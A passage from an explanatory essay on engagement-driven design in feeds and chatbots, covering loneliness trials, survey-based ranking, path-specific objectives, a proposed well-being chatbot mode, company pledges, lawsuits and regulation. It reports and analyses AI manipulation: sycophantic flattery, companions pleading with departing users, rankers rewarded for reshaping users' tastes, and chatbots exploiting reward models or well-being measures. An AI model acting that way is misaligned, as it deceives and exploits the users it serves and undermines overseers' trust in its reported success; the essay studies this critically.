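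The two long trials differ on whether people feel better understood by a chatbot as the weeks go on. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, this feeling grew with the sycophantic chatbot, whereas in the British trial it declined with every version of the chatbot. The trials used different models and questions, and half of the British participants were arguing about government policy, where there is less to understand about a person.

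### Whether companions relieve loneliness

The best argument for companion apps is that some people have nobody else to talk to. In an earlier study led by De Freitas, 314 people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. De Freitas and colleagues cite it in their paper on farewells as evidence that such conversations can relieve loneliness, because people feel heard. Kirk and colleagues cite other work that reports better moods and, among students, fewer suicidal thoughts. De Freitas has therefore published evidence that companions comfort people and that they manipulate them, and the same app can do both.

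The findings on longer use are less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

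Loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, and so did the time people spent socialising. Every participant used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group, and a change of season could account for both declines.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who used it less, even after adjusting for how they were at the start. This is the result critics of companion apps usually quote. But the researchers didn't assign people different amounts of time, so longer use may not have caused the difference. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week, for example, would probably become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

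The results from the random assignments were more mixed. People given the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users. For a given amount of daily use, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, the opposite of what we would expect if the more engaging design were more harmful. But this comparison favors the voice, because it holds daily use constant even though the voice increased it. These advantages also tended to disappear among the heaviest users.

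People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but also less dependent on the chatbot. The greater loneliness resembles the slightly worse emotional health that Kirk and colleagues found after emotional conversations. The lower dependence seems to conflict with their finding that such conversations increase reliance, but Kirk and colleagues compared emotional conversations with debates about policy, while Fang and colleagues compared personal topics with a free choice of subject.

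Much of the disagreement about loneliness may come from when researchers measure it. If a conversation makes a lonely person feel better for two hours, a survey right afterward will show a benefit, but one the next morning will not. The British trial found that people's moods were better after talking to a warm chatbot, but it found no lasting change.

The average results also depend on who took part. Most people in these trials were not especially lonely, and 71.5% of those in the OpenAI and MIT trial had never used a companion app. If a chatbot helped a few isolated people a great deal and did nothing for everyone else, the average would look like no effect. The average could also hide a benefit to isolated people and a harm to people who, like Martin with his quiz team, had social ties to give up.

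A trial modeled on the Facebook experiments could separate these possibilities. Researchers would recruit people who already use a companion app, including many who live alone, and pay a random half to stop for six weeks. They would ask about loneliness at random moments of the day, so that the answers didn't all come just after a conversation, and record what people did with the freed time. If the isolated users became lonelier without the app and stayed lonelier, the app had been doing them some good. If they missed it badly for a week and then felt no worse than before, their attachment was a poor sign of benefit.

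To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would also need to randomise how long people use the chatbot, for instance by limiting some to ten minutes a day and others to an hour. To test for wanting without liking, they would let people keep the chatbot after the paid part of the trial and use it as much as they wanted, and ask them once a day whether they were glad of the time they had spent. They would then look for people whose hours went up while their answers got worse.

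## How objectives, products and laws could be changed

The right remedy depends on the failure. A daily time limit would help someone who scrolls past midnight, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot from calling a hopeless business plan excellent.

| What goes wrong | Example | Remedy aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| A ranker rewards pull instead of value | The countdown of shocking moments | Survey answers and quality scores in the ranking |
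| A ranker gains by changing people's tastes | Owen and the celebrity feuds | Path-specific objectives |
| Training on approval favours flattery | Nadia's short story | Training on how things turn out later |
| A product holds on to people who want to leave | Jessie's "one more thing" | An exit without friction |
| People use a product more than they planned to | The phone trial | Limits that users set for themselves |
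| People stay because everyone else does | Leila's Instagram account | Rules that apply to everyone at once |

Most of these remedies cost the company engagement, at least at first, and several of them give the software a new number to exploit.

### Asking people what they value

The obvious remedy for a ranker trained on clicks and viewing time is to give it better evidence of what users value. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reviews what platforms have learned from trying this. It draws on published research, leaked documents and a one-day workshop with people from seven large platforms. Some of its findings rest only on what participants said about their own companies, which outsiders can't check.

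The usual method is to ask a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" A model learns to predict how everyone else would answer, and the ranker adds the prediction to each post's score. Five of the seven platforms already used such surveys.

The predictions are rough: one platform put their correlation with people's real answers at about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. In the model of value plus pull, if people's answers measured value perfectly, picking the post with the highest predicted answer out of 500 would yield a value of about 0.6. Ranking by engagement yields 1.4 in the first version of the model, so there a platform that dropped engagement and relied on surveys would serve its users worse. But in the version where the posts with the most pull tend to be the least worthwhile, ranking by engagement yields about −1.1, and the surveys still yield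 0.6.

Surveys should help most where the posts people engage with differ from the ones they value, as seems to happen with politics. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began ranking political posts partly by whether users were predicted to call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The following year it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

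Platforms also use quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who is looking at it. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-like. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than it would have been without the change. Facebook removed some of its quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. Those users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active after two years.

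According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In a test of that length, YouTube would have seen only the loss. Longer tests are an easy improvement, but both results measure activity, and people can come back more often to a product that does them no good.

There is little evidence that better ranking improves people's lives. Ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its switch to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general well-being. People who left Facebook altogether gained only 0.06 SD, so reordering the posts is unlikely to do much more. Questions about specific experiences work better. One participant said that a platform can reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers,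 but can hardly raise their general well-being.

Survey answers depend heavily on the wording, which the company chooses. People give most things a 4 or 5 out of 5, so YouTube has offered options up to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can also try different wordings until the answers to an innocuous question support a decision it already wanted to make. Former Facebook employees say the company picked "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation.

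The timing of the question also matters. A question that appears as soon as a clip ends has the same weakness as the charity's video app. Some platforms instead ask people about their last session when they next open the app, which is close to asking about the countdown the next morning. But anyone who regretted the session enough to delete the app never sees the question. A single answer about a hundred posts also gives the ranker little information about which ones caused any regret.

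Buttons such as "see less like this" let people say what they don't want to see, but on most platforms a few percent of users at most use such controls. Some users report posts that break no rule in order to harm a rival. Even so, Facebook trained a model on clicks of the X that dismisses a post and on similar signals, and used it in ranking. "Worth your time" answers rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral posts fell by 8% to 10%. Dismissals by a few people can therefore improve the feed for many who never use the controls.

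### Removing the reward for changing people

Surveys don't stop a ranker from gaining by changing the person who answers them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training that takes away the gain. In Owen's case, only the first of the two routes from recommendation to reward would count:

- recommendation → what Owen watches now → reward (counted)
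- recommendation → Owen's tastes → what he watches later → reward (not counted)

To leave out the second route, path-specific training scores each plan as if Owen's tastes had developed as they would have under some default. It maximises the reward calculated from the ranker's action and those default tastes, whereas ordinary training uses the tastes that the action itself produces.

At a discount factor of 0.9, converting Owen to celebrity feuds was worth 43.6, while serving his present tastes was worth 40. If the default is that his tastes stay as they are, the training scores every feud-filled visit at two clips, because that is how many he would have watched with his original tastes. The plan to convert him is then worth only 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20, and is worse than serving his present tastes at any discount factor.

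The ranker still responds to changes it didn't plan. In a toy example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent takes the long path, unless the person is already in the river for some other reason, in which case it takes the short one. Similarly, if Owen's sister gets him interested in the feuds, the ranker will show them to him.

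The designer has to choose the default. The most principled choice is to simulate how tastes would develop under a policy the designer trusts, such as random recommendations. Where that isn't possible, the designer can assume that tastes drift naturally according to some rule or stay fixed. This method resembles the comparison with safe shifts, but instead of penalising a shift in tastes, it only stops the ranker from being rewarded for one.

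Farquhar and colleagues tested all three defaults in the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues. Each slowed the drift in readers' interests but didn't stop it. None meaningfully reduced accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time. The simulated readers were designed to grow more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

The method therefore works only if people's tastes are what the paper calls stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. A puzzle box is stable because it opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. People's tastes may be less robust. In a simulation by Mitelut and colleagues, a person ended up with a single option even though the AI only recommended whatever it rated highest, so there was no incentive for a path-specific objective to remove.

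The method also requires a causal model of how recommendations change people. Experiments can't establish these effects beyond a single step without further assumptions, so a company would have to trust its model. The company also decides which parts of a person the ranker may not use. In the simulation, the ranker could use readers' loyalty but not their interests, on the reasoning that a good service may fairly build loyalty. A company could classify a compulsion to check the app as loyalty and let the ranker keep using it.

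The correction also has to apply to launch decisions. In the simulation, the corrected score determined which programs the procedure copied. If a company trained its ranker this way but then launched whichever version brought the most people back, it would restore the incentive it had just removed. The correction also wouldn't help the viewer of the countdown, who already had an appetite for shocking moments.

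### A chatbot mode for the longer term

Most chatbots have one objective for every kind of request. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this suits coding or summarising, where a user can judge the answer at once, but not advice about her life. They want each provider to offer most users at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. The user would also choose a role for the chatbot. A "concierge" does what she asks, a "collaborator" thinks the matter through with her, and a "coach" challenges her. When the coach pushes back, it would give a short reason tied to her own goals, and she could overrule it.

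One example is a user who keeps asking what a love interest's silence means. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time. Repeated over several weeks, it may keep her from facing the truth, but ratings of individual replies would not penalize it.

Anderson and colleagues describe training signals at three levels of cost. The cheapest scores individual replies for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or sympathising without agreeing. A more expensive signal comes from a model that uses the conversation so far to predict how things will turn out. The most expensive compares whole conversations by what people report afterwards, and favours those that left them with less regret.

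Suppose the prediction model rates the likely outcome from 0 to 10, and the chatbot's reward for each reply is the change in that rating. A reply that raises the rating from 4 to 7 adds 3, and one that lowers it back to 4 subtracts 3. The rises and falls cancel, so the chatbot gains nothing by upsetting a user and then soothing her. This technique, called potential-based shaping, speeds up learning without changing which behaviour earns the most reward overall, so it can't correct a badly chosen outcome.

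All three signals leave room for a chatbot to score well without helping. It could copy a coach's mannerisms and ask "How might he see it?" in every reply. The prediction model is a kind of reward model, and a chatbot could learn to exploit it, as version 12 of Meta's characters did with their reward model. Follow-up surveys are harder to game, but they take people's time and require very personal information. A chatbot could also lower regret by persuading people that a bad decision had been fine, or by keeping them from finding out that it was bad.

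Anderson and colleagues concede that measurement is difficult, but argue that companies already train on engagement, which also affects people's lives and which nobody audits. That is fair, but it justifies a small trial of the proposed mode more than training on the results. They report no such trial.

Making the mode optional partly answers the charge of paternalism, but it also means the mode will reach few people. In an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to switch the setting on, whereas 35% left them hidden when that was the default. More than half the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' last experiment picked the sycophantic chatbot when given a free choice. Those who pick the coach will probably be people who already suspect they need one, so Martin, who is happy with his evenings, would not turn it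 on.

### Limits, exits and goals

Changes to the product around the model are quicker to make. Most people in the phone trial chose to set themselves time limits. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced a gentler measure, a message during long sessions that asks whether it is a good time for a break and has "Keep chatting" as one of its two buttons. This reminder helps people who have lost track of time, but those who know the time and can't stop will press "Keep chatting".

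Letting users say goodbye without trying to keep them takes almost no work to build. The well-being app Flourish never tried to keep departing users in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, so companion apps can work without doing so. This behaviour is also among the easiest to check, since anyone can send a few hundred scripted farewells and read the replies. However, a company determined to keep people could wait an hour and then send a notification that the companion has one more thing to say.

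Time limits are crude because they count minutes, and an hour with a chess app may be worth more than ten minutes of quarrelling. A user could instead describe what she wants from a feed in a sentence. Some participants at the 2024 workshop thought generative AI would make this practical, though others doubted that people who ignore a button would write a sentence. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could look for warning signs across conversations, such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, and then slow down and point out the pattern. The company would have to closely monitor the user's state of mind to do that, and the same information would be very useful for keeping her on the chatbot.

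They also argue that product features won't last if training still rewards approval, because the model will work against them. For example, a written instruction not to plead when a user says goodbye would have to counteract whatever had made the chatbot plead.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that spending less time in the product often means it worked. It also said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

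That promise doesn't cover return visits. According to the press account of the April 2025 update, the sycophantic candidate won its trials because people came back more often, so a company could have kept the promise and still released the same model. Break reminders are also compatible with counting return visits, since someone who stops at midnight and comes back at breakfast still counts as a daily user.

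Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* promises that the company's chatbot, Claude, will carry no advertising. It argues that even adverts kept separate from the answers would give the company an incentive to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic makes its money from subscriptions and business contracts, and says it will openly explain why if it ever needs to revisit the decision.

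Dropping adverts removes one reason to want people's time, but a company that relies on subscriptions still gains from habit and attachment, because a subscriber who stops visiting will soon cancel. Anderson and colleagues make this general point about retention targets and usage-based prices. Anthropic has published a constitution that describes the character it wants Claude to have, and it uses this document in training. The company says Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to it.

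OpenAI began piloting adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is at most about $1 a year per user, whereas ChatGPT Go, the cheapest subscription, costs $96 a year in the United States. The pressure from advertising is therefore still small, but Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* reports that the company's target for advertising revenue is $2.5 billion.

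The way advertisers pay affects which conversations earn the company the most money. OpenAI sells adverts by the view, by the click or by results such as a purchase. When advertisers pay by the view, each further exchange is another chance to show an advert. A short chat about running shoes earns more than three hours of comforting someone at night if they pay by the click instead. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) reports that most campaigns now pay for clicks or aim for results. For now, then, advertising probably rewards frequent visits and talk of shopping more than long conversations.

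The same article reports a forecast by the analysts New Street Research that commercial chats will grow from 45.9 billion this year to nearly 380 billion by 2030, while the share of chats that carry adverts will rise only from 20% to 28%. If "commercial chats" are the chats that carry adverts, the total number of chats would have to grow about sixfold. Some of that growth could come from new users, and the rest would have to come from existing users chatting more.

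OpenAI says that adverts never influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it labels adverts and keeps them separate from the answers. Its advertising policy has a category for personal vulnerability, which includes grief and loneliness. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* describes controls meant to keep adverts out of such conversations. People on the free tier can turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages a day.

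Outsiders can check some of this, such as whether an advert is labelled. Two verification firms, DoubleVerify and IAS, are also running pilots that let advertisers check whether their adverts appear next to suitable conversations. But a user can't learn from these pilots whether the model that answered her was chosen because it got people to return.

Researchers can also test for flattery and for pleas to stay, and Anderson and colleagues propose that providers rerun such tests after every major update. But the chatbots of Williams and colleagues passed standard tests while harming a susceptible 2% of users. The list of rewards used in training and the numbers that decided each launch would be conclusive evidence, but companies publish them only in part. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes regular independent audits and a strict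 separation between the staff who optimise adverts and those who align the model. The audits would be more useful if they covered launch decisions, because separating the two teams does little if both report to someone who watches how often users return.

### Design as a choice

Infinite scroll works as its designers intended, so people who sue over it can't claim that it malfunctioned, as they usually could if a car's brakes failed. They have to argue that the designers were careless to choose that design.

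In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury accepted that argument against Meta and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury found that both companies were negligent and that this was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, which California law allows only for malice, oppression or fraud.

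Section 230, a federal law of 1996, generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore targeted features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than users' posts. Meta says the case is an attempt to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment. Judge Carolyn Kuhl disagreed. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* reports that she saw substantial evidence that Instagram's design did harm independently of its content. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) dates the ruling to June.

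Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too, so the verdict may not stand. Meta says teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". This is a good argument against sweeping claims about a generation, but a weaker one against the verdict, because a substantial factor needn't be the only one. The jury decided what had probably happened to one person, so the verdict is weak evidence about the average user and is compatible with the small average effects in the deactivation trials.

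Separating design from content works well for autoplay but badly for ranking. A claim that Instagram showed Kaley certain clips because similar clips keep people like her watching is partly a complaint about the clips themselves. Legal Reader lists recommendations among the features her lawyers criticised, so the appeal may test whether the argument extends to them. The ranker's selection is central to human wireheading, but Section 230 makes it the hardest part to bring before a jury.

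About 3,300 similar claims are pending in California's state courts and 2,400 in federal court. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case about children's safety and mental health. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

Chatbot makers can less easily blame other people's posts, because their own products generate the replies. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence and that ChatGPT contributed to his death. OpenAI denied causing his death and told the court that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

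In an earlier case, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that a Character.AI companion had contributed to her son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbot wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the companion's design was negligent.

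### Rules for companions and feeds

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take steps against rewards at unpredictable intervals, the schedule that made cues most attractive to rats. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. The remaining rules address deception and crisis, and an operator could comply fully while training its chatbot on whatever keeps adults talking.

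Another California law, SB 976 of 2024, regulates the ranking system more directly by restricting personalised "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Industry groups challenged it as a limit on free speech, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court largely declined to block it.

China has gone furthest in regulating AI companions. Its internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final rules took effect in July 2026. The draft told providers not to make dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and barred emotional companions from obstructing users who want to leave, which would outlaw the replies that De Freitas and colleagues collected. The ban on design goals is harder to enforce than the ban on obstruction, because a company can train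 its product to increase return visits without writing down that it wants dependence.

Limiting one person's use would not free Leila. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, applies to everyone in an age group at once. But it removes good uses as well as bad ones, and it can't help a 20-year-old student.

The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A feed that takes up half an hour of most users' day would probably fall short of that threshold. The Digital Services Act is more useful here. It requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling and to assess the risks their design poses to users' well-being. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations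 breached the act, which TikTok disputed. The act also requires yearly independent audits and lets the Commission demand an explanation of how a ranking system works. A regulator could use those powers to ask which metrics a platform uses to decide whether a new ranker replaces the old one.
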